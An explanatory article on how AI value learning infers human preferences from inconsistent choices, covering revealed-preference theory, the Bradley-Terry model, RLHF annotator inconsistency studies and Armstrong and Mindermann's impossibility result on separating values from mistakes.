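# Learning human values from inconsistent choices: stated preferences, revealed preferences, and telling change from noise

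## How does a machine infer what someone values?

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want from evidence about them, so that a machine can act on it. Designers use it when they cannot write the goal down. A programmer can define a win in chess in a few lines of code, but nobody has managed the same for "a helpful answer". Designers instead collect examples of human judgement, drawn from what people say and what they choose, and fit a numerical model of people's wants to them. What people say and what they choose often disagree, and neither is steady. The same person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday. Much of the field's difficulty is in deciding what these inconsistencies mean.

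The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". A value is something broader, such as honesty or a quiet life, that matters to a person and lies behind many separate preferences. A utility function gives each option a number, with a higher number for X than for Y whenever the person prefers X. This only works if the preferences are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z). The counterpart in AI is a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it.

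AI researchers often treat values and preferences as the same thing. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values.

### Statements and choices

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, whether in an answer, a rating of importance or a written instruction. A revealed preference is what an observer infers about her wants from her choices.

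People can state preferences about things they cannot choose. A person can prefer one lottery prize to another even though she cannot pick which one she wins, so the only way to learn her preference is to ask her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret her answer, either as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind or as one more piece of behaviour, like reaching for a cup.

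Choices have a different weakness: they reflect beliefs as well as wants. Someone who picks a university course acts on what she hopes for and on what she thinks the course will lead to. If she is wrong about the course, an observer who looks only at her choice will misjudge what she wants.

The judgements that train chatbots are hard to classify as either stated or revealed preferences. An annotator, who is paid to assess a model's outputs, reads two answers and marks the better one. Smart and colleagues trace this practice to the economics of revealed preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, treat the same kind of data as survey answers. Both readings are defensible, because the annotator makes a choice but does not have to live with it.

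### Samuelson's consistency condition

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economics could do without mental states. Under this proposal, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means only that she takes tea when she could have had coffee. Most economists did not go that far, but they still use his method to derive a ranking from a record of choices.

Some records of choices fit no ranking, so the method needs a condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person who picks exactly one thing each time satisfies it if, whenever she picks X when Y is on offer, she never picks Y from another menu that also contains X.

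Suppose a café offers tea and coffee on Monday, and a customer picks tea. On Tuesday the café adds orange juice, and she picks coffee. Monday's choice puts tea above coffee and Tuesday's puts coffee above tea, so no single ranking produces both. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state the general result that a ranking can account for a person's choices if and only if removing options the person did not choose never changes the choice.

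The coffee may have been a slip, but other explanations fit equally well. The customer may have learned something from the menu. In one example from philosophy, a visitor gladly stays at a friend's house for tea, but on the next visit leaves in a hurry when the friend offers tea or cocaine. The visitor likes tea as much as before but has learned something about the friend. The customer might also choose in two stages. Rubinstein and Salant describe people who first rule out any option that another option on the menu clearly beats, then take their favourite from what remains. If juice clearly beats tea, and the customer likes coffee more than juice, she will take tea from the short menu and coffee from the long one. An observer could test this explanation, because it implies that she will never take tea from a menu that includes juice.

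Choices can also be inconsistent across a longer chain. A person may choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. No two of these choices contradict each other, but no ranking fits all three. Economists therefore use the strong axiom, which also rules out such cycles. According to the encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference*, a consumer's demand fits a ranking exactly when it satisfies this axiom, and a utility function also exists under an added continuity condition.

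One careless purchase is enough to fail these tests, even if a thousand others fit perfectly. Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* proposed measures of how far a record of choices departs from consistency, applied them to 38 consumers and found their behaviour very close to optimal. To infer values from imperfect choices, an observer also needs a theory of how the imperfections arise.

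### The Bradley-Terry model

The theory that machine learning mostly uses is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a value v and makes choice a matter of probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their values. If the values are equal, the person picks each option half the time. As the gap grows, she becomes more likely to pick the better option, but never certain to.

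The formula can also infer values from choices. If a person picks A over B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1, so the value difference is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. If she also picks B over C three times in four, the two differences add up to 2.20, and the model predicts that she will pick A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A few comparisons can therefore give predictions about pairs that nobody has tested.

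The formula assumes that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random, which researchers call noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the model doesn't allow ties, assumes transitivity, and gives an option the same reward whatever else was available. The last of these restrictions rules out the customer who switches to coffee when juice becomes available.

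Only the differences between values matter, since adding 5 to every value doesn't change any of the probabilities. The size of those differences depends on how much noise the modeller assumes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one, in which random error with a spread of s affects each comparison. In the general model, the log-odds equal the value difference divided by s, and the Bradley-Terry model is the case where s is 1. Choosing A three times in four therefore fixes only the ratio of the value difference to s, at 1.10. The value difference is 2.20 if s is 2, and 0.55 if s is one half.

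This matters when comparing two people. Suppose Anna picks A over B three times in four, and Ben picks it nine times in ten. Ben may care twice as much about the difference, or he may care exactly as much as Anna but be half as noisy in his choices. Their choices fit both explanations equally well, so choosing between them requires an outside assumption about noise.

The inferred values also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which brought this approach to modern neural networks, assumed that people answer completely at random 10% of the time and follow the Bradley-Terry formula otherwise. On that assumption, an observed rate of 75% means a rate of about 78% among the answers that aren't random, so the same choices imply a value difference of 1.25 instead of 1.10.

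### From choices to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this reasoning to behaviour in general by searching for the reward function behind it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that scores well on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between reward function and behaviour a planner, meaning whatever process, rational or not, turns a person's wants into actions.

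A machine can infer what a commuter values from the route she walks to work. The route along the river takes ten minutes longer than the direct one, but she takes it on three days out of four. The system assumes a planner, usually a noisily rational one, and looks for the reward function that makes the recorded walks most probable. If her other trips suggest that each minute of walking lowers her reward by 0.1, the detour lowers it by 1.0. To explain her choices, the river route's total reward must still be 1.10 higher than the direct route's, so the system assigns the river a value of 2.10. A large part of the method's appeal is that the system can use this reward function to plan a walk for her in a city she has never visited, where a copy of her habits would be useless.

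If the assumed planner is wrong, the inferred values can be wrong too. The commuter may not care about the river at all if she has never noticed the direct route on the map and a colleague's lift explains the fourth day. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated suboptimal actions mislead a system that assumes noisy rationality, because random errors should not keep favouring the same option.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses comparisons in place of everyday behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps:

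1. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions.
2. They collect human preferences between pairs of its answers and train a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which don't require human opinions. Lambert reports that most work on the preference stage still relies on Bradley-Terry models.

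Inconsistency enters in the second step. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the strength of this push as one minus the probability that the model already assigned to that choice. Suppose four annotators compare the same two answers, and three prefer A. Once the gap in scores reaches 1.10, each vote for A pushes with a strength of 0.25 and the single vote for B pushes back with 0.75, so the gap stops changing. The dissenting vote has made the preference for A look weaker, which is the only effect it could have had.

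Both methods usually assume one fixed reward function. A standard reward model takes in a question and an answer, but has no input for who is judging, when they are judging, or what else they have already seen. Smart and colleagues classed 53% of the papers they read as treating values as static. That figure is uncertain because their annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time, but there is little doubt that the basic model treats values as static, since its formula has no term for time.

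### Five sources of inconsistent choice

People choose inconsistently for at least five reasons. They make random errors. They have systematic biases, which push their choices away from their values in a consistent direction. Their choices depend on context, including which options are offered and how the question is worded. Sometimes they have no preference and answer only because someone asked. Their values also drift, so an old choice and a new one may each reflect what they valued at the time.

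Suppose a woman chooses between tea and coffee on 100 mornings and takes tea on 75 of them. Any of the five could produce that record.

| Source | How tea comes to 75 mornings in 100 | What she values |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | She likes tea somewhat better, and now and then picks up the wrong cup | Tea |
| Systematic bias | She takes whichever cup stands at the front, and tea stands there on 75 mornings | Coffee |
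| Dependence on context | She takes tea from a menu of two, and coffee on the 25 mornings when there is also juice | Tea or coffee, depending on the menu |
| Absence of any preference | She repeats whichever drink the waiter names first, which is tea on 75 mornings | Neither |
| Drift | She takes tea for the first 75 mornings and coffee for the last 25 | Tea before, coffee now |

The Bradley-Terry model gives the same result in every row, a preference for tea of 1.10. The fitting procedure maximises the log-likelihood of the record, which is 75 ln(p) + 25 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of tea. This peaks at p = 0.75. It depends only on the two counts, so the order of the mornings, the position of the cups and the presence of juice have no effect, and the model treats the 25 coffees as chance. In the case of drift, it still predicts tea on the next morning with a probability of 75%,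 although she has not chosen tea for 25 days.

More data helps only if random error is the true explanation. The estimate of 1.10 has a standard error of about 0.23 with 100 mornings and below 0.01 with 100,000 mornings in the same proportions. For the woman who prefers coffee and takes the nearest cup, the larger sample makes the estimate more precise but leaves it wrong.

The Bradley-Terry model tolerates many errors when they are random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 preference labels drawn from the model, 33.6% of which differed from what a noiseless judge would have given. Training followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The result supports the common expectation that noise averages out, but the experiment used exactly the kind of noise that the model assumes. Human errors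 may not fit that assumption. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, also uses a teacher that errs at random, and acknowledges that systematic bias could lead to poor inference.

There is a reasonable defence of the simple model. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, one can call that a weak preference for A and train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for people who weigh real considerations differently from one occasion to the next. Their objection is that models of this type do not separate such people from those who have no preference at all, or from those whose answers follow the wording or the order of presentation. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it is difficult to see what weak preference the average of those numbers would describe. (Nor can choices by themselves establish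 which picks were mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove.)

RLHF data make the separation harder still. A similar scoring method works well for chess because players meet many opponents many times. In RLHF, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), there are nearly as many answers to rate as there are comparisons, and some questions are much harder to judge than others. A reward model with a single noise level will treat hesitation over a hard question as a small difference in value. Ghafouri and colleagues add that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Without repeated judgements and some record of when and how each question was asked, the data contain little that could distinguish a person who has changed her mind from one who was not paying attention.

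## How inconsistent are people's answers, and is the inconsistency random?

If people's errors are random, as noisy rationality assumes, they should go in both directions. More than fifty years ago, two psychologists tested this by asking people to express the same preference in two ways. Most of the contradictions they found went in the same direction.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets, each pairing a safe bet with a long shot that had roughly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined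 owning each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it than for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot whenever they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students also didn't seem indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4, and the average for safe choices was 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

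Over the six pairs in the main analysis, the answers divided like this:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% (a) | 42.5% (b) |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% (c) | 45.9% (d) |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random slips could produce such a table. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that students misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The two error rates cancel out of the algebra, which leaves

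p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side comes to about 0.29 here, but p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p fits. It reaches 0.25 when p is one half, and the model then requires b and c to be equal, but they are 42.5% and 3.1%. The model failed in the same way in two further experiments. It could be made to fit by assuming that pricing errors inflate the long shots more than the safe bets, but such errors would be a bias rather than random noise.

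The psychologists explain this by arguing that people use different methods for the two tasks. To price a bet, they start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In the second experiment, a larger prize on the long shot raised its price relative to the safe bet's, but didn't affect how often students chose it. Potential losses affected the choices but not the prices. Reversals fell from 83% of safe choices in the first group, who named the least they would accept for a bet, to 51% in the second experiment, where students named the most they would pay.

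In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money. A roulette wheel set an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for that offer. Otherwise he played it. His price determined only whether he sold the bet, not how much he received for it, so misstating it could only cost him money. Each student answered three times and heard his earlier answers before giving the final one. Six of them still reversed whenever they had chosen a safe bet, and another five did so sometimes.

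The experimenter then tried to persuade these 11 students to change their answers. One of her arguments was that she could sell a student the long shot at his own high price, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that back at his lower price, and start again, making a little money each time. Nine students changed at least one answer, three of them only after hearing about this scheme. The other two refused and insisted their answers reflected how they felt.

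In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a near-certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600 points three times out of three. He also priced each bet three times, asking 400 each time for the safe one and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. Repeating either question alone would have made him look very reliable. A system that learned from his choices would rank the safe bet higher, while one that learned from his prices would rank the long shot higher, and more repetitions would make both systems more confident.

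Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, extended the finding from students to casino patrons in Las Vegas, and found it on losing bets as well as winning ones. The result challenged economists' theories in particular, because they derive choices and prices from the same values. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the reversals persisted. They even seemed to get stronger with real incentives, although that depends on how they are measured. Collins and James (2015) describe the phenomenon as robust to Grether and Plott's changes, but add that Cox and Grether reduced it in 1996.

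The general warning from the 1971 experiments, that the form of a question can systematically affect the answer, applies to RLHF. But the experiments don't show that scores and comparisons of chatbot answers must also conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues describe preference reversals as cases where people choose A but rate B higher on a numerical scale, whereas the numbers in the 1971 experiments were prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work had found that ratings of how attractive a bet was behaved much like choices.

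### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

In Slovic's later account of results like these (1995), as Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people construct a preference when asked for one, rather than consulting a complete ranking of their options. They use whichever considerations seem relevant at the time, and wording can change which ones do. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates are equivalent.

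The political scientist John Zaller described political opinions similarly. On his account, a person holds a mixture of considerations, and each answer is a draw from that mixture. Suppose someone has five thoughts about whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss an election, three in favour and two against, and answers with whichever comes to mind first. She will say yes 60% of the time. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to her answers would give a value difference of 0.41 in favour of refusing, which is a fair summary of her mixed feelings, but only for that wording. If the question mentioned censorship, one of the two opposing thoughts might come to mind first, and most of her answers might become no.

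In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later survey research in which the distribution of answers changed dramatically when "I don't know" was added as an option, and in which non-attitudes did not predict what people did.

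Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information about what matters to the person. In principle, researchers can tell the two apart by asking a question twice in the same words and then again in different words. An answer that changes only with the wording suggests a constructed preference, while one that changes even when the wording stays the same suggests that the person had no opinion. If Zaller's account is right, this test is less reliable, because someone who draws on mixed considerations will also give different answers to the same wording.

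Non-attitudes distort the results least when people without opinions are equally likely to pick either option. Their answers then pull the estimated value difference towards zero but don't favour either option. Habits distort the results more because they can favour one option, as with the woman who repeated whichever drink the waiter named first.

### Deliberate variation

People also vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked participants the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier experiments. Others came one after another, and they told participants in advance that the question would repeat. A large majority varied their answers in both cases. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report that 71% did so when the repetitions were back to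 back. Nearly all of this variation occurred on questions where neither option was clearly better.

An earlier version of the study gives three possible explanations: people's tastes fluctuate, people make mistakes, or people choose to randomise. The first two are less plausible when participants change their answers despite being told that a question is being repeated. Tastes are unlikely to shift within seconds, and a participant who has just answered a question knows what she said. She may be randomising to hedge. If the experimenter pays out on one answer at random, choosing A twice and B once gives her a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B, and she may prefer that to getting either one for certain.

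*Deliberately Stochastic* accepts this interpretation and cites supporting work by Dwenger and colleagues, who found that a large fraction of people chose lotteries between the available allocations and that German university admissions showed similar patterns. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney objects that the existing experiments cannot separate the rival theories. He ran a new experiment to separate them, and attributes most of the mixing to inherently random choice. He also found some evidence of a taste for mixtures and of an inability to rank the options, but together these explained a small proportion of the data.

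The dispute matters when a system acts on what it learns from people's choices. If someone chooses A twice and B once, a Bradley-Terry model estimates A's value as 0.69 higher than B's, and a system that maximises the resulting reward will supply A every time. That is sensible if choosing B was a slip, but if the person wanted some of each, the system has treated her preference for variety as noise. The back-to-back repetitions also give a baseline for detecting drift, because they show that many people's answers vary even when their values have had no time to change.

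### Repeated ratings of chatbot answers

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets from AI research. In PRISM, people scored a chatbot's answers in conversation. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

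Both counts include differences that a careful annotator ought to report. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involve identical chatbot answers. In the rest, the person gave different scores to different answers, which is what the task asked for. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. By the definitions in the PluriHarms appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings put the more harmful request higher by more than 15 points, as expected. The PRISM data also contain an unexplained discrepancy, since a robustness check at the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 pairs and an inconsistency rate of 55%.

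The three remaining pairs in PluriHarms are better evidence, because the researchers judged that the two requests in each differed only in wording. For these pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

| Subject of the two requests | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
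| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large swings were about equally common in the bottom two rows, but only the app's swings look like random error, since they went both ways and almost cancelled out. For the reactor, one wording lowered the average by 15 points, and adding more annotators would not remove that gap. The gap is a bias only if the two requests are equivalent. One asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader could reasonably see sabotage in the first and reckless engineering in the second. A single researcher made these judgements about the pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

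They also examined the 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave the same answer, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these by hand into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Example, with the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
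| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a user's remark about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent so, as they acknowledge, the 57% figure does not show how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general.

The classes also depend heavily on what Ghafouri and colleagues thought a person could have a preference about. They labelled a case a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference behind it. That class included all 18 cases with greetings or other generic content, seven of the eight factual questions, and none of the other 18 cases. Some of this pattern was bound to appear because the type of content was one of the criteria for classifying the cases, yet they take the pattern as support for their taxonomy.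 Only four of the 44 cases involve contested values, so there is only weak support for the claim that these failures are common in the judgements that matter most for alignment.

The scheme has no clear place for a real change of mind. The person who scored the geocaching answer 89 and then 15 may have learned in between that it was wrong, or may have wanted something shorter the second time. The closest class, genuine preferences, is meant for people who are still undecided, and the researchers looked for moderate scores with a moderate difference between them. Someone who moved from 90 to 10 after becoming convinced that chatbots should never take political sides would not fit.

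### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency by grouping the requests by theme and looking at how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this variance by the variance they would expect in a random selection of that person's scores. They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

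This measure can penalise good judgement. If an annotator judges every request by its severity, whatever the theme, and each theme contains a similar mix of mild and severe requests, her scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall, so her ratio is close to 1. A colleague who gives 95 to everything about weapons, including museum pieces, and 20 to everything about privacy gets a ratio of 0. Both annotators might give exactly the same scores if they rated the requests again a week later.

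The same example suggests another explanation for one of the paper's main results. Annotators with low ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and mean score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency tends towards permissiveness. An equally possible explanation is that people who react to an alarming theme as a whole also give high scores to its mild requests.

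The 18.6% is hard to reproduce from the appendix. There, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. When they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%). When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% equals the sum of the two, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of removing inconsistent people. Without a comparison that drops half the annotators at random, it is unclear how much of that effect comes from consistency. Some verdicts would probably change anyway, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled the dataset with borderline requests.

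Ghafouri and colleagues could not use demographic or psychological traits to predict who would be inconsistent. In their statistical model, the theme of the requests explained over four times as much of the variation in the ratio as the annotator's identity. If the measure is roughly right, that is a reason to look at which questions produce unstable answers before deciding which people to exclude.

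Li and colleagues instead treat disagreement between people in the same data as information about their values. Annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm scores, or 6.9% once the analysis allowed traits to interact, while features of the requests explained 27%. They also found that personalising models improved predictions of individual judgements. This is evidence of stable differences between people, but nobody rated the same request twice, so the data cannot show how much of the remaining variation would persist if the same people answered again.

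One objection the paper addresses is that richer noise models could account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each annotator a separate error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that the four classes need different treatment: a developer should exclude a non-attitude, collect a constructed preference more carefully, and fix the task that produced an artefact. They add that standard noise models work badly when errors lean towards permissiveness. The first argument is stronger, because the second depends on the doubtful ratio. Even so, a statistical model could include a class of people who have no preference. The obstacle is still that ordinary RLHF data lacks repeated questions.

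Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and performed consistently on clear-cut items, and that they vary with wording and content. A few careless workers therefore can't have produced all the inconsistencies, but people who are usually careful may still have had brief lapses, and an exchange of greetings is where one would expect someone to click without thinking.

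The main question for developers is whether filtering or weighting annotations by consistency produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues say this remains open. Their case for collecting repeated ratings is stronger than their case for excluding annotators, partly because repetition is cheap. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

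### A three-day retest

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and said which they preferred, and whether it was slightly or much better. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so in 74% of the comparisons where they had first rated it much better (34 of 46) and 59% of those where they had rated it slightly better (17 of 29).

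The difference between strong and slight preferences fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which a larger gap in value should produce steadier choices. But the sample is too small to confirm the difference, which is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. That standard error also treats all 75 comparisons as independent, though they come from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some disagreements may be slight preferences that faded rather than reversed.

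Even a much larger retest of this design would not show why people's answers are inconsistent. Setting ties aside, agreement would be 68% if everyone preferred one of the two answers and picked it 80% of the time, or if people had completely firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. A third session would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same choice all three times in 52% of cases. A fourth would barely distinguish them, because they predict the same choice all four times in 41% and 44% of cases, respectively.

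Because agreement was low, the researchers kept only strong preferences for their main experiments, which left 291 pairs. Their reward model predicted 72.8% of these correctly. That is close to the rate at which people agreed with their own earlier strong preferences, but a model might be able to score higher. For example, if people pick their preferred answer 85% of the time, they will agree with themselves about 74% of the time, while a model that always predicts the preferred answer will be right 85% of the time. Dropping the slight preferences made the test data cleaner, but it also means we can infer little from the 72.8% about how well the model would do on questions where people are torn.

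## Can choices alone show which of them are mistakes?

A retest measures how consistently a person answers, but a consistent answer can still be a mistake. Suppose a man smokes a cigarette every evening. He may enjoy smoking, or he may want to stop and fail every time. His behaviour is the same in both cases, so watching him for another year would not show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could not work out from that alone which actions served the person's values.

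### Splitting behaviour into values and a planner

They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, R, which represents the person's values, and a planner, p, which turns those values into actions. The result is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the man's policy, so it can predict everything he will do and would learn nothing more by watching him. It still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function, and they prove that any reward function will fit. To do this, they pair an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns the man's actual policy.

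The smoker has two actions, smoking and not smoking. Here are three pairs that explain what he does:

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | How a system would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | It has no reason to do anything |
| Maximiser: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Supply cigarettes |
| Minimiser: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Keep cigarettes away from him |

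All three predict a cigarette every evening, but they give conflicting advice about how to help. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate, and an algorithm can build them from any policy. The recipe for the maximiser gives a reward of 1 to whatever the man does in any situation. That may look like common sense when he smokes as usual, but it also implies that if he lights the wrong end of the cigarette, he wanted to. The minimiser implies that everything he has ever done was the worst thing he could have done.

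Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. First, the scale of the rewards is arbitrary, but this is harmless because it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Second, an observer who has seen a person in only a few situations may be unable to choose between reward functions, but can fix this by watching the person in more situations if the person acts optimally. Neither point helps with the smoker, because the observer doesn't know whether the smoker acts optimally.

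Acting on the wrong reward function can leave a person much worse off. Regret is the gap between the best total reward the system could have achieved for the person and the reward it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem, which implies that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. In the smoker's case, let rewards run from −1 to 1. A system that always supplies cigarettes has a regret of 2 if he values smoking at −1 and not smoking at 1. If it instead tosses a coin each evening to decide, its average regret is 1 whether he has those values or the reverse, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

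The gap also appears in the formula a statistician would use to judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability the statistician gives planner p before seeing any behaviour. The sum can't be computed without these probabilities. The statistician can supply them by assuming noisy rationality, which puts all the probability on one kind of planner.

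### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

An obvious reply is that the degenerate pairs are contrived, and that a sensible learner should prefer simple explanations. This reply works against many similar impossibility results in machine learning. To test it here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument has four steps:

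1. Every pair that explains the policy also contains it, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each degenerate pair is the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "give 1 to this action and 0 to all others, then take the highest". These pairs are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Two minus signs turn any explanation into its opposite. If the man dislikes smoking and has a weak will, there is an equally good explanation in which he has exactly the opposite values and a planner that reverses them before acting. Its program is hardly any longer.
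4. A realistic explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement, shows how much information the last step involves. In one experiment, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to specify how large the bias is for each product and person, but the policy contains only what people paid.

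Parts of this argument are informal, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is a single character. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions between explanations are short, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer. A proof would require a definition of "realistic", and a good definition would probably solve the original problem.

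They support the conjecture with evidence that judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a lottery puzzle was the rational one, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and scientists have also long failed to find a simple procedure for separating people's values from their errors, which suggests that the conjecture is true but doesn't prove it.

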